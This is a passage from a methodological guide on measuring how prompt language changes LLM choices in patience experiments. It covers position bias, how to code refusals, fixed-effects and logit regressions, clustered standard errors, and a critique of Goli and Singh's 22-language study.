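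Counterbalancing cancels the direction of the position bias but pulls the choice share towards 50%, so a share of one half still doesn't show what the model prefers. If being listed first adds α to an option's score, the gap in favour of the later sum is κΔV + α when it comes first and κΔV − α when it comes second, where ΔV is the difference in value. The bias cancels when the two gaps are averaged, which leaves κΔV. For example, if κΔV = 1 and α = 2, the gaps are 3 and −1, which correspond to choice shares of 95% and 27%. Averaging the shares gives 61%, but averaging the gaps gives 1, which corresponds to 73%. Buchanan and Foster average the gaps. With sampled answers, this works only if neither share is 0% or 100%, because the log-odds of those shares are infinite.

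Position bias matters most in close decisions. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better in every respect. It happened in 14% of pairs with a real trade-off between risk and return, and in 42% of pairs that the model should have valued equally. A model can therefore show no position bias on an easy control problem but plenty on the problems being studied.

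### Position bias outside English

Position bias is stronger in some languages than in others, so a fixed order can distort the choice shares differently in each language. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice knowledge questions in five languages, keeping the correct answer in the same position (first, second, third or fourth) throughout each run. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst placement for five of the models. The models wrote brief reasoning before answering, but their extended "thinking" modes were off.

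| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In 30 of 32 comparisons across the eight models, the gap between the best and worst scores was larger than in English. Some of this is noise, because Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions in English but only 1,425 in each other language, and the gap grows when scores are less precise. Noise could explain DeepSeek-V4's small differences, but not GPT-5.2's 20.8 points in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5 in Arabic. The pattern also differs between models, so you can't infer much about one foreign language from a check in another.

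*Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which tested models that read both images and text, also found more position bias outside English in all three model families, and nearly twice as much in two of them. By contrast, when a small Qwen model judged which of two texts was better in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), it had little overall preference for either position in English or Swahili. Yet after the texts swapped places, it gave the same verdict only 63% of the time in English and 48% in Swahili. With 100 pairs per language, this is weak evidence, but it shows that a model with little net bias can still give very unstable answers.

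A difference in position bias between languages can look like a difference in preference. Suppose a model would choose the later sum 60% of the time in both English and Chinese, but in 20% of its Chinese answers it picks the first option regardless of content. If the later sum is always listed second, its Chinese share is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, which gives a false language effect of −12 points. If each order is used half the time, the share is 58%. Counterbalancing removes ten of the twelve points. The other two remain because the answers that ignore content are split evenly between the options, which pulls the share towards 50%.

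Studies disagree about whether reasoning removes the position effect. Li and colleagues found almost no effect in DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking mode on. But when Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, the position effect grew in all four, and by more than the weight they gave to returns. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can reason its way to the correct answer to a knowledge question wherever that answer is listed, but a close choice between portfolios has no correct answer. A study of choices should therefore counterbalance the order of options for reasoning models too.

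### Labels and scripts

In these experiments the first option is usually labelled A, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. To separate the two, a researcher can also run versions in which the first option is labelled B. Buchanan and Foster tested randomly chosen labels, though only in English, and found no meaningful difference.

Other scripts cause practical problems. The Cyrillic letter А looks like the Latin A but has a different character code, so a program searching for the Latin letter will miss it. The Cyrillic В looks like the Latin B but is the third letter of the Russian alphabet, after Б. Digits are safer, but an Arabic reply may write 2 as "٢", and a Japanese one may use the wide character "２". The program has to accept all these forms in every language.

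The same applies to probabilities. One label can correspond to several text units, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of these units. This method doesn't work for a label that the model splits into several units, because the first unit may not identify the option.

The probability outside the labels also matters. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a refusal that begins "As an AI model", which appears in the data as the text unit "As". The usual procedure discards such units and rescales the rest to 100%. If "1" has a probability of 12%, "2" has 28% and everything else has 60%, the rescaled share for "2" is 70%, which hides the likely refusal. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability outside the labels even with Buchanan and Foster's English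 prompts.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

People who take a survey rarely give invalid answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), the rate was between 0.2% and 0.8%. Models in the same study ignored the requested format, listed several options, or declined to make a hiring decision. In *AIPsychoBench*, which used ordinary psychological questionnaires, only 50% of Claude 3.5's answers and 87% of Gemini 2.0's were valid.

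Refusals can also depend on the language and the topic. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), every model refused two medical translation requests when prompted in Norwegian, so the paper left both out of its main analyses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded any question that at least one model refused completely. Two of the excluded questions, on left–right politics and on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, were also the ones people most often declined to answer. Excluding such questions keeps the comparison even, but it removes the sensitive topics on which answers may differ most between languages.

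The treatment of missing answers can create a language effect by itself. Suppose a researcher makes 100 calls in each language, with these invented results:

| | English | Malay | Malay minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose later | 57 | 40 | |
| Chose sooner | 38 | 40 | |
| Refused or unreadable | 5 | 20 | |
| Share for later, missing answers dropped | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Share for later, missing coded as sooner | 57% | 40% | −17 |
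| Share for later, missing coded as later | 62% | 60% | −2 |

The same 200 calls give an effect of −10, −17 or −2 percentage points, depending on how the missing answers are counted. There may also be no effect, because if three of the five missing English answers and all twenty missing Malay ones would have been "later", the true share of "later" answers is 60% in both languages. This could happen if the model tends to give long explanations in Malay when it chooses to wait, and the program can't read long answers.

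Dropping missing answers is harmless only if they would have split between the options as the valid ones did. Coding them all as one option distorts the shares even then. With a true share of 60% in both languages and the same missing rates as before, coding them as "sooner" gives 57% in English and 48% in Malay, a false effect of −9 points.

A researcher can calculate the range of possible results without knowing the missing answers. If L of N calls chose the later sum and M are missing, the share lies between L/N and (L + M)/N. In the table, that is 57% to 62% in English and 40% to 60% in Malay. The lowest possible language effect is therefore 40 − 62 = −22 points, and the highest is 60 − 57 = +3. The gap between them always equals the sum of the two missing rates, here 25 points. The true uncertainty is wider because these bounds don't include the random error of the draws.

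Bounds can also show that a result holds up despite missing answers. Mistral's model refused 42% of the Swiss votes in Romansh and answered yes to 82% of the others. Even if every refusal counted as a no, its share of yes answers would be 48%, compared with 17% in German. Missing answers alone could explain that difference only if the model had also refused more than about 37% of the German questions.

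Bilingual readers who don't know which result the study expects can recover the choice from unreadable answers, and the study can report the refusal rate in each language as a separate finding. This is better than two common shortcuts. Repeating a call until the model gives a valid answer amounts to dropping the invalid ones. Forcing the output to be "1" or "2" produces a choice every time, but it shows what the model picks when it can't refuse, which may not be what a user would see.

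### What to record for each call

Each call should have its own row in the data, including calls that failed. An invented example:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and provider | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, Anthropic |
| Date and time | 5 December 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Decision problem | 1,000 tokens in one month or 3,000 in thirteen months |
| Version | Malay, second translation, third wording |
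| Order and labels | 1 = later, 2 = sooner |
| Full prompt | the exact text, including any system instructions |
| Settings | temperature 1, reasoning off, length limit 200 text units |
| Repeated draw | 17 of 50 |
| Raw reply | "1" |
| Status | valid (or refused, unreadable, cut off, technical failure) |
| Choice | later |
| Probabilities of the labels and of everything else | not revealed by this provider |

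The choice column should name the option, not the label, since "1" means the later sum in half of the calls. The status column separates a refusal, which is part of the model's behaviour, from a lost connection, which the researcher can safely retry. A reply that hit the length limit needs its own code because one limit may cut off more answers in some languages than in others. The same answer can take more text units in Malay than in English, for example. If the raw replies are saved, other researchers can correct a faulty program or recode the refusals without calling the model again, which may be impossible once the company has withdrawn it.

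## Comparing languages within the same problem

If every decision problem has the same number of valid answers in every language, subtracting one overall choice share from another gives the average language effect. In real data, these numbers often differ. The model may refuse more often in Malay when the sums are large, a run may stop halfway, or the researcher may combine two experiments that used different problems. Each language's overall share then comes from a different mix of problems. In the invented data below, most of the English answers are about a generous offer and most of the Malay answers are about a poor one.

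| Later option | English: chose later | Malay: chose later | Malay minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 tokens in 13 months | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56 of 160 (35%) | +15 |
| 3,000 tokens in 13 months | 112 of 160 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | +15 |
| All answers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | −15 |

The model is 15 points more willing to wait in Malay on both problems, but the bottom row makes it look 15 points less willing. A regression with fixed effects recovers the +15. It describes each answer as

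y = αᵢ + βₗ + ε

where y is 1 if the answer picks the later sum and 0 if it picks the sooner one. The fixed effect αᵢ is a separate constant for each problem, βₗ is the effect of language l (zero for English, the reference), and ε is whatever remains. On any one problem, the expected Malay share minus the English share is (αᵢ + β) − αᵢ, so the constant cancels. It doesn't cancel in the bottom row. There, the English answers come from problems whose constants average 60% and the Malay answers from problems whose constants average 30%, so the raw difference is 15 + 30 − 60 = −15.

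The regression weights each problem in proportion to n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers in the two languages. The weighting makes no difference here, because the effect is +15 on both problems. But in the earlier invented figures, the Russian effect was +20 on the poor offer and −15 on the generous one, an average of +2.5. If 90 of the 100 Russian answers about the generous offer were missing, the regression would give +14.6. When effects differ this much between problems, it is safer to calculate the difference for each problem and average them with equal weights.

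Statisticians use the same equation to compare models that have answered the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that with two models the test is equivalent to a paired t-test on the differences. It also shows why each question needs its own constant. In data on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157 in a regression with a constant only for each subject, about the same as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Adding a constant for each question reduced it to 0.0130. In a study of languages, one constant for all the money problems and another for all the moral dilemmas would likewise be too coarse.

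### Adding models and option order

With several models, each can have its own constant for each problem and its own language effects:

y = αᵢₘ + βₗₘ + ωₗₘ × s + ε

The subscript m is the model. The variable s is the order of the options, coded +½ when the later sum comes first and −½ when it comes second. The coefficient ω is the position bias, which can differ between languages and models. With this coding, β is the average of the language effects in the two orders. If the orders were coded 1 and 0 instead, β would be the language effect for only the order coded 0.

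A researcher could instead estimate a single β for all models, but this can hide opposite effects. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large shift in opposite directions on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and their average shift of 0.2 units describes neither model. A separate β for each model is also more useful to someone choosing between models.

### What fixed effects leave in

Giving each problem its own constant in the regression removes only what is the same in every language, such as the sums and dates. A translation error in one language remains, so the estimated effect of that language includes it.

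Adding more constants does not solve this. A constant for every combination of problem and language would absorb both the fault and the language effect, because each combination has only one text. Thellmann and colleagues could estimate the effect of translation errors because they had marked the errors in each question. A study of choices can compare independent translations instead. Suppose one Malay translation gives an effect of +20 and another gives +10. The average is still +15, but the researcher now knows that changing the translator alone changes the result by ten points. This comparison would not reveal a fault that both translators share.

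Language-specific noise is also left in. Suppose a fraction λ of the answers in one language (the lapse rate) ignores the content of the options and splits evenly between them. A true share of p then becomes

(1 − λ)p + λ/2

which is a change of λ(½ − p). With a lapse rate of 30%, a share of 20% rises by 9 points and a share of 70% falls by 6. A constant for each problem cannot absorb these changes, because they occur in one language only. If the model usually prefers the sooner sum, most shares are below one half, and random answering in a language looks like patience.

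### Percentage points and log-odds

The regressions above are linear probability models, which treat the choice, coded as 0 or 1, like any other number. Their coefficients are easy to read because they are in percentage points. Their weakness is that a language cannot add the same number of points to every problem. If the model already chooses the later sum 95% of the time, adding 15 points would give 110%.

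A logit model avoids this by adding the language effect to the log-odds:

ln[P(later) / P(sooner)] = αᵢ + βₗ

A coefficient of 0.8 means little to most readers, so researchers usually convert coefficients into changes in probability. With β = 0.8, a share of 20% becomes 36%, 70% becomes 84% and 95% becomes 98%. Thellmann and colleagues predicted the probability of a correct answer twice for every observation, once with a translation error and once without, and averaged the differences. In their results, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 0.65 to 0.72 corresponded to a loss of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

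Estimating a separate constant for each problem distorts the logit when there are few answers per problem. With one answer in each of two languages, the estimate of β tends towards twice its true value, however many problems there are. Conditional logit solves this by removing the constants. Consider only the problems where the model chose the later sum in exactly one of the two languages. The odds that this language was Malay are

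exp(αᵢ + β) / exp(αᵢ) = exp(β)

so αᵢ drops out. (Economists also use the name "conditional logit" for the choice model that Buchanan and Foster equate with softmax. The method here is a way of estimating a logit with fixed effects.)

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 problems, once in each language. The model chooses the later sum only in Malay on 30 of them, only in English on 10, and gives the same answer in both languages on 60. Conditional logit drops the 60 and estimates β as ln(30/10), or 1.1. The linear model keeps them and estimates an effect of (30 − 10)/100, or +20 percentage points. If the researcher adds 900 problems so easy that the model gives the same answer in both languages, the conditional logit estimate stays at 1.1, while the linear estimate falls to +2 points.

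Both results are correct. The logit coefficient measures how language shifts close decisions, and the linear coefficient measures how often a user would get a different answer on this set of problems. With repeated draws, conditional logit drops only the problems where every answer in every language is the same. That could be most of the problems for recent models that switch abruptly from one option to the other, so a study using conditional logit should report how many problems it dropped.

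A mixed-effects logit keeps all the problems. It treats their constants as draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates. It can also include random slopes, which let the language effect vary from problem to problem:

ln[P(later) / P(sooner)] = α + aᵢ + βₗ + bᵢₗ

Here aᵢ is how far problem i departs from the average problem, and bᵢₗ is how far the language effect on that problem departs from the average language effect. If the estimated spread of bᵢₗ is large, as it would be for the invented Russian figures, the average effect is a poor guide to any single problem. Without the random slopes bᵢₗ, the analysis would overstate how well the average applies to new problems.

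One of the mixed model's extra assumptions is that a problem's constant is unrelated to how often the researcher asked that problem in each language. This is false in the unbalanced table, where most of the answers about the generous offer were in English. When there are few answers per problem, the estimate then moves towards the misleading raw difference. The software can also fail without the researcher noticing. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations with yes-or-no data, a mixed model could estimate the variation between groups as zero even though the simulation had included some.

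The linear model with a constant for each problem is a good starting point for most comparisons of languages, because it estimates the difference between languages in percentage points. A logit is a useful check when many shares are close to 0% or 100%.

### A new trade-off or a constant pull

So far, β has been a single number for each language. To find out what has changed, the researcher lets it depend on the stakes and the delay. Goli and Singh's choice model shows how, after adding a constant cₗ for a general pull towards waiting:

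ln[P(later) / P(sooner)] = cₗ + (1/μₗ) × ln(r/1000) − [ln(1 + δₗ)/μₗ] × g

As before, r is the later sum, g the extra wait in years, δ the discount rate and μ the noise parameter. Each language has its own constant and its own weights on the reward and the wait. The table starts from the English values in the earlier invented example and shows three ways Malay could differ.

| In Malay | Constant | Weight on ln(r/1000) | Weight on each year of waiting |
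|---|---|---|---|
| No change from English | 0 | 2.10 | −1.47 |
| Lower discount rate | 0 | 2.10 | −0.68 |
| Constant pull towards waiting | 0.79 | 2.10 | −1.47 |
| Noisier answers (μ doubled) | 0 | 1.05 | −0.73 |

A study that measured only the response to delay would confuse a lower discount rate with noisier answers, because the delay weights are similar in the two cases (−0.68 and −0.73). Measuring the response to reward as well distinguishes them, because a lower discount rate changes the ratio of the two weights. Noise halves both weights and leaves their ratio at 0.70, so the trade-off between money and time stays the same as in English.

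In a regression with a constant for each problem, these differences are estimated by interactions, the products of a language indicator with ln(r/1000) and with the delay. The constants absorb the English response to reward and delay, and the interactions measure how far the Malay response departs from it. The sum and the delay have to vary separately across problems. If larger sums always came with longer waits, the regression could not separate their effects on the model's choices.

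Interactions can be misleading in a linear probability model. A language effect of 0.8 in log-odds raises a share of 5% by about 5 points and a share of 50% by 19. If the problem with the 5% share has a small reward and the one with the 50% share has a large reward, the linear model will show a language effect that grows with the stakes, even though the effect in log-odds is the same. Interactions are therefore easier to interpret in log-odds.

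### Goli and Singh's 22 languages

Goli and Singh used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, at temperature 1. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later one came 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after that, and its size followed from a yearly interest rate of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200%:

r = 1000 × (1 + interest rate)^(months/12)

Nine delays and seven rates make 63 decision problems, and the later sums range from 1,004 to 27,000 tokens. GPT-3.5 answered each problem 100 times in each of the 22 languages. GPT-4 was slower and about thirty times as expensive, so it answered each problem ten times per language.

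Goli and Singh prompted the models to assume that they were survey participants paid in tokens and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". Because the models sometimes replied that they had no preferences, Goli and Singh inserted into each conversation an invented reply in which the model agreed to take part. The results therefore describe how the models choose when they accept the role of participant. Each option was listed first in half of the prompts. The translations are the weakest part of the design because they were produced by a separate instance of GPT, which is from the same family as the models under test.

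On average, GPT-3.5 chose the later sum 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%. The shares were highest in Malay (37.2% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4) and lowest in Russian (6.6% and 4.9%). GPT-4 gave 630 answers in each language, so random draws alone cannot explain its 24-point gap between Malay and Russian. Careless answers might explain part of it. If GPT-4 would otherwise have chosen the later sum 16% of the time in Malay, answering 38% of the questions at random would raise that share to 29%. In Russian, it can have answered at most about 10% at random, since half of those answers would have picked the later sum and only 4.9% of all its answers did.

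GPT-3.5's failure to respond to interest shows how a raw comparison can mislead. In a regression without fixed effects, each additional 1,000 tokens appeared to make the model 0.9 points less likely to wait, but this was an artifact of the design, which offered the largest sums only with the longest delays. Adding a constant for each language left the figure at −0.9, because every language had the same sums. Adding a constant for each combination of language and delay changed it to +0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero, so offering more money made no detectable difference for a given language and delay.

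Goli and Singh interpret this as a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model compares the dates first and the sums only if the dates are the same. To test this, they offered GPT-3.5 a choice between 1,000 tokens and a larger amount on the same date. It chose the larger amount 74% of the time, and more often when the difference was greater. So the model could respond to the sums, but it still chose the smaller one about a quarter of the time, even though the larger was obviously better.

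The printed statistics also imply that these mistakes were much more common in some languages than in others. Adding a constant for each language raised the share of variance that the regression explained from 0.4% to 9.2%. Every language had the same number of answers, so the share of correct choices had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across languages. The same calculation for the choices between sooner and later sums gives about 8.5 points. GPT-3.5's answers thus varied more by language on the problem with an obvious answer than on the one about patience. Differences in comprehension, translation or random answering could account for much of the apparent difference in patience.

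### Weak and strong future tenses

Goli and Singh also tested whether the models were more patient in the ten languages that Chen classifies as having a weak future tense, such as Malay, German and Mandarin, than in the twelve with a strong one. An appendix reports a regression of GPT-3.5's choices on the type of language, with a constant for each combination of delay and interest rate. GPT-3.5 was 2.8 percentage points less likely to wait in the strong group. Including the constants doesn't change the estimate, because the design is balanced, but it lowers the standard error from 0.9 to 0.7 points. Both standard errors are too small for a comparison of 22 languages, because they assume that choices on different problems in the same language are independent.

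Two languages, Malay and Russian, account for the whole difference between the weak group's average of 23.2% and the strong group's 20.4%. Without Malay, the weak group's average falls to 21.6%, and without Russian, the strong group's rises to 21.7%. Removing the language that contributes most to the difference from each group would shrink any small effect, but a general effect of grammar should not disappear completely when 20 of the 22 languages remain.

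For GPT-4, which did respond to interest, Goli and Singh estimated δ and μ by finding the values that made the observed choices most probable, first for each language and then for each group as a whole. The table gives the 95% intervals for the yearly discount rate. A rate of 2 means that a token a year from now is worth a third of a token today.

| GPT-4 | Weak future tense | Strong future tense |
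|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
| Reasoning before the choice | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

GPT-4 was less patient in the strong group under both methods. Assuming the estimates for the two groups are independent, the difference in discount rate is about 0.25 for the plain choices, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.42. With reasoning, the difference is about 0.10, and the interval from −0.02 to 0.22 includes zero. Reasoning also raised the overall share of choices for the later option to 34.5% and changed the order of the languages. The method of asking therefore affected the discount rate more than the type of language did.

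The level of these estimates is also doubtful. When Goli and Singh replaced the tokens with US dollars in English, GPT-4's discount rate was 1.19, compared with 0.04 to 0.3 in the human studies they cite. They set the top interest rate at 200% because this was far above human discount rates, but the strong group's estimate is about 208%. Even the best offer was not quite enough to make GPT-4 indifferent, so the figure depends on the formula holding beyond the range of offers tested. The formula also has no constant, so if GPT-4 tended to avoid the later option regardless of the sums and dates, the estimate would show this as a high discount rate.

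The outcome in the main text's fixed-effects regression is how much GPT-4's written reasoning dealt with a given topic, not what GPT-4 chose. Another instance of GPT translated the reasoning into English, and an algorithm then identified the topics from the words. In strong-future languages, the reasoning dealt 21% less with risk and uncertainty, 14% more with other uses for the money and 8% less with urgent needs. Goli and Singh suggest that attitudes to risk may therefore explain the difference in patience, but the regression does not test whether reasoning about risk is associated with choosing to wait. The paper contains no such regression for GPT-4's choices, but anyone could run one using the replication files Goli and Singh posted with the published version.

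A better test of the grammatical explanation would keep the language constant. Because comparisons between languages have so many confounds, Banerjee and Urminsky varied the verb tense of the options within English, in nine studies with 3,744 people. Tense sometimes affected choices, but mainly when nothing else in the text indicated the timing. Goli and Singh's options all gave exact dates, so on this evidence tense should have had little influence. It would be easy to run the same kind of test on a model, changing only the tense.

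### Newer models

Several studies have since tested newer models on related problems, and the difficulty with GPT-3.5 persists. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not follow this pattern, including several that reason before they answer. When a model does not follow it, a difference between languages in how often the model chooses to wait cannot be interpreted as a difference in discount rates.

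Some newer work includes many languages but changes other things along with the language. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* had eight models answer a survey that measures patience and five other preferences. The models played the parts of about 70,000 real respondents from 74 countries. Each prompt included the respondent's demographic details, location, local language and amounts of money adapted to the country. The models reproduced some differences between individuals but matched the differences between countries poorly. Because language and country change together, a fixed effect for each survey question cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require giving a model the same respondent's details in two languages.

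The user's country can affect a model's choices even when the prompt language stays the same. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) varied only the user's country and asked five models whether to accept between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay. On average, the models required $12.20 for users in European countries and $7.50 for users in African ones. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. With two of the three prompts, Mistral Large 3's average for each continent was between about $9 and $18, but with the third it was $25 for every country.

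Anyone repeating Goli and Singh's experiment on current models would need to check that the model can do the task in each language. *EconEvals* includes a check they could use directly. In a second version of its patience test, the prompt states the annual interest rate the user wants the model to apply, so each choice has a correct answer. If a model applied a stated rate of 10% accurately in English but not in Malay, a gap between the two languages in the original test would not be good evidence of a difference in patience.

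## How uncertain the estimate is: clustered standard errors

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the study. For a choice share p from n answers, the usual formula is √[p(1 − p)/n]. It assumes that the answers are independent, which is rarely true when a model answers the same decision problem many times.

Suppose a model answers ten problems in Malay, 100 times each. It picks the later sum every time on two of the problems and never on the other eight. It therefore picks the later sum in 20% of its thousand answers, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But the model's answer to each problem never varies, so the 990 repeat answers add no information. A researcher who wrote ten new problems of the same kind could easily find that the model picks the later sum on none of them, or on four. For a claim about such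 problems in general, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/10), or 12.6 points, because the study has only ten independent observations, one per problem.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct for this with a method from the social sciences. The researcher sorts the answers into clusters, which are groups whose errors may be correlated. Here each cluster holds all the answers to one problem. The clustered standard error is

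√{SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ [s(i, c) − s̄] × [s(j, c) − s̄]}

SE₀ is the usual standard error, s(i, c) is answer i in cluster c (1 for the later sum, 0 for the sooner one), and s̄ is the average of all n answers. The sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same cluster. If answers to the same problem tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are no more alike than answers to different problems, the products cancel out, leaving SE₀. When every problem has the same number of draws, averaging the draws on each problem and taking the usual standard error of those averages gives nearly the same result.

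Miller gives translated questions as an example of clustering. The 2,500 questions in the mathematics test MGSM are 250 problems, each asked in several languages. For Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error of the average score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, it tripled the standard error.

### More draws or more problems

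If all clusters have the same size m, and any two answers in a cluster have the same correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect (Cameron and Miller, 2015, *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*). Dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

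GPT-4 answered Goli and Singh's 63 problems ten times in each language. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 630 answers carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. At GPT-4's average choice share of 16%, the standard error for one language rises from about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The table shows how other designs would compare with the same share and correlation.

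| Problems | Draws per problem | Total answers | Effective answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 63 | 4.6 |
| 63 | 10 | 630 | 115 | 3.4 |
| 63 | 100 | 6,300 | 125 | 3.3 |
| 630 | 1 | 630 | 630 | 1.5 |

Going from ten draws to a hundred takes ten times as many calls and barely reduces the standard error. Using the original 630 calls on 630 different problems would more than halve it.

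For choices between two options, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between problems. Miller considers a case where the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The variance between problems is then 1/12 and the variance from random draws averages 1/6, so ρ is one third. For newer models that switch sharply from one option to the other, ρ is close to 1, and extra draws help only near the switching point.

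Lowering the temperature does not avoid the problem. In the same example, a temperature of 0 removes the randomness of sampling but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every probability becomes 0 or 1.

### The standard error of a language effect

These figures are for a choice share in a single language. In a comparison of two languages, part of the correlation cancels out, because a problem that makes the later sum unattractive does so in both. The researcher can calculate the language effect on each problem and then the standard error of the average effect. Following Miller's formula for two models that answer the same questions, its square is

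[ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K] / N

where N is the number of problems, K is the number of draws per problem in each language, ω is the standard deviation of the true language effect across problems, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of a single draw in the two languages.

Suppose there are 63 problems, ten draws per problem in each language, a share of about 16% in both languages, and ρ = 0.5. Treating all 1,260 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points. If language has the same effect on every problem, the correct standard error is 1.5 points, so ignoring the clusters makes the estimate look less precise than it is. If the effects vary across problems with a standard deviation of 25 points, like the invented Russian effects of +20 and −15, the correct standard error is 3.5 points.

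Clustering is therefore still necessary when the regression gives each problem its own constant. The constants remove differences in how attractive the problems are, but language can still affect each problem differently. Cameron and Miller warn that fixed effects in general usually leave some correlation within clusters.

### Choosing the level

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster should depend on how the researcher sampled the observations and how the treatment was assigned. Researchers often check whether the errors are correlated or whether clustering changes the result, but the paper argues that neither check is a good guide. In a study of languages, the researcher therefore has to decide what would change if the study were repeated and what would stay the same.

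Suppose a company's product asks exactly these 63 questions and the company wants to know how GPT-4 answers them in Malay. If the company repeated the test, it would use the same problems, so only the random draws would change. With the figures above, the standard error is 1.0 point. The usual formula gives 1.5 because it counts the fixed differences between problems as random error. Clustering by problem would give 3.4, which greatly overstates the uncertainty. Abadie and colleagues call it a misconception that unnecessary clustering does no harm.

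A claim about problems that the model hasn't seen does require clustering by problem. Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements of the Political Compass, likewise treating them as a sample of the political statements that the questionnaire could have contained.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on people in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Experimenters would compare people's responses to two short lists of words, such as nouns and verbs, and then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. They treated the participants as a sample of people but didn't treat the words as a sample, even though other words might have given a different result. Clark wanted the analysis to treat both as samples. His argument applies even more strongly to a study of a single language model, because there is only one participant and all the variety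 comes from the problems.

A standard error clustered by problem still measures only how much the estimate would vary across new sets of problems of the same kind. Goli and Singh's 63 problems share one template per language, so their clustered standard error leaves out the uncertainty from how the template was translated.

A claim about a trait of languages, such as their future tense, requires standard errors clustered by language, because every answer in a language has the same value of the trait. Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with earnings data on 2.6 million people in the 2000 US census. They compared earnings in states where at least 55% of people had some college education with earnings in the other states. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0312 with clustering by state, 26 times as large.

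They then compared people with and without a college education, both of whom live in every state. Clustering by state again gave a large standard error, 0.0269. Their own method, which estimates a separate effect of college in each state, gave only 0.0035. That method could not be used for future tense, because no language in the data has both a weak and a strong future tense.

### Twenty-two languages

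The standard error of 0.7 points on GPT-3.5's 2.8-point gap between languages with weak and strong future tenses is too small because Goli and Singh clustered by the combination of language, delay and interest rate rather than by language alone. This makes 1,386 clusters of 100 answers. Each language has 63 of them, which the calculation treats as independent even though anything peculiar to Malay, for example, is shared by all 63 Malay clusters. Cameron and Miller warn against the same mistake in studies of state policies, where some researchers cluster by state and year together when they should cluster by state.

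When clusters are this large, even a small correlation within them can greatly increase the standard error. Goli and Singh's regressions imply that differences between languages account for about 4.2% of the variance in GPT-3.5's choices, which is a within-language correlation of about 0.042. With 6,300 answers per language, the design effect is 1 + 6,299 × 0.042, or about 265, so for this comparison the 138,600 answers carry about as much information as 520 independent ones. In a study of earnings across 49 US states that Cameron and Miller describe, the correlation within states was only 0.032, but with an average of 387 people per state, the correct standard error for a state-level variable was 3.7 times the usual one.

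The simplest correction is to reduce each language to a single number, its choice share, and compare the ten weak-future languages with the twelve strong-future ones. Within the two groups, the shares have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore

8.7 × √(1/10 + 1/12) = 3.7 points

which is about five times the published figure. The 95% interval runs from −10.6 to +5.0 points, so the data do not even show whether GPT-3.5 is more or less patient in languages with a strong future tense.

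The discount rates for GPT-4 probably have the same problem, because the formula used to estimate them has no term for differences between languages within a group. The interval from 0.07 to 0.42 for the difference between the groups is therefore likely too narrow.

### Languages with common ancestors

Even 22 is too high a count of independent cases, because the languages belong to nine families. The ten with a weak future tense are four Germanic languages (Danish, German, Norwegian and Swedish), two closely related pairs (Finnish and Estonian, Malay and Indonesian), and Japanese and Mandarin. A model may behave alike in Malay and Indonesian because they share much of their vocabulary, regardless of how they mark the future.

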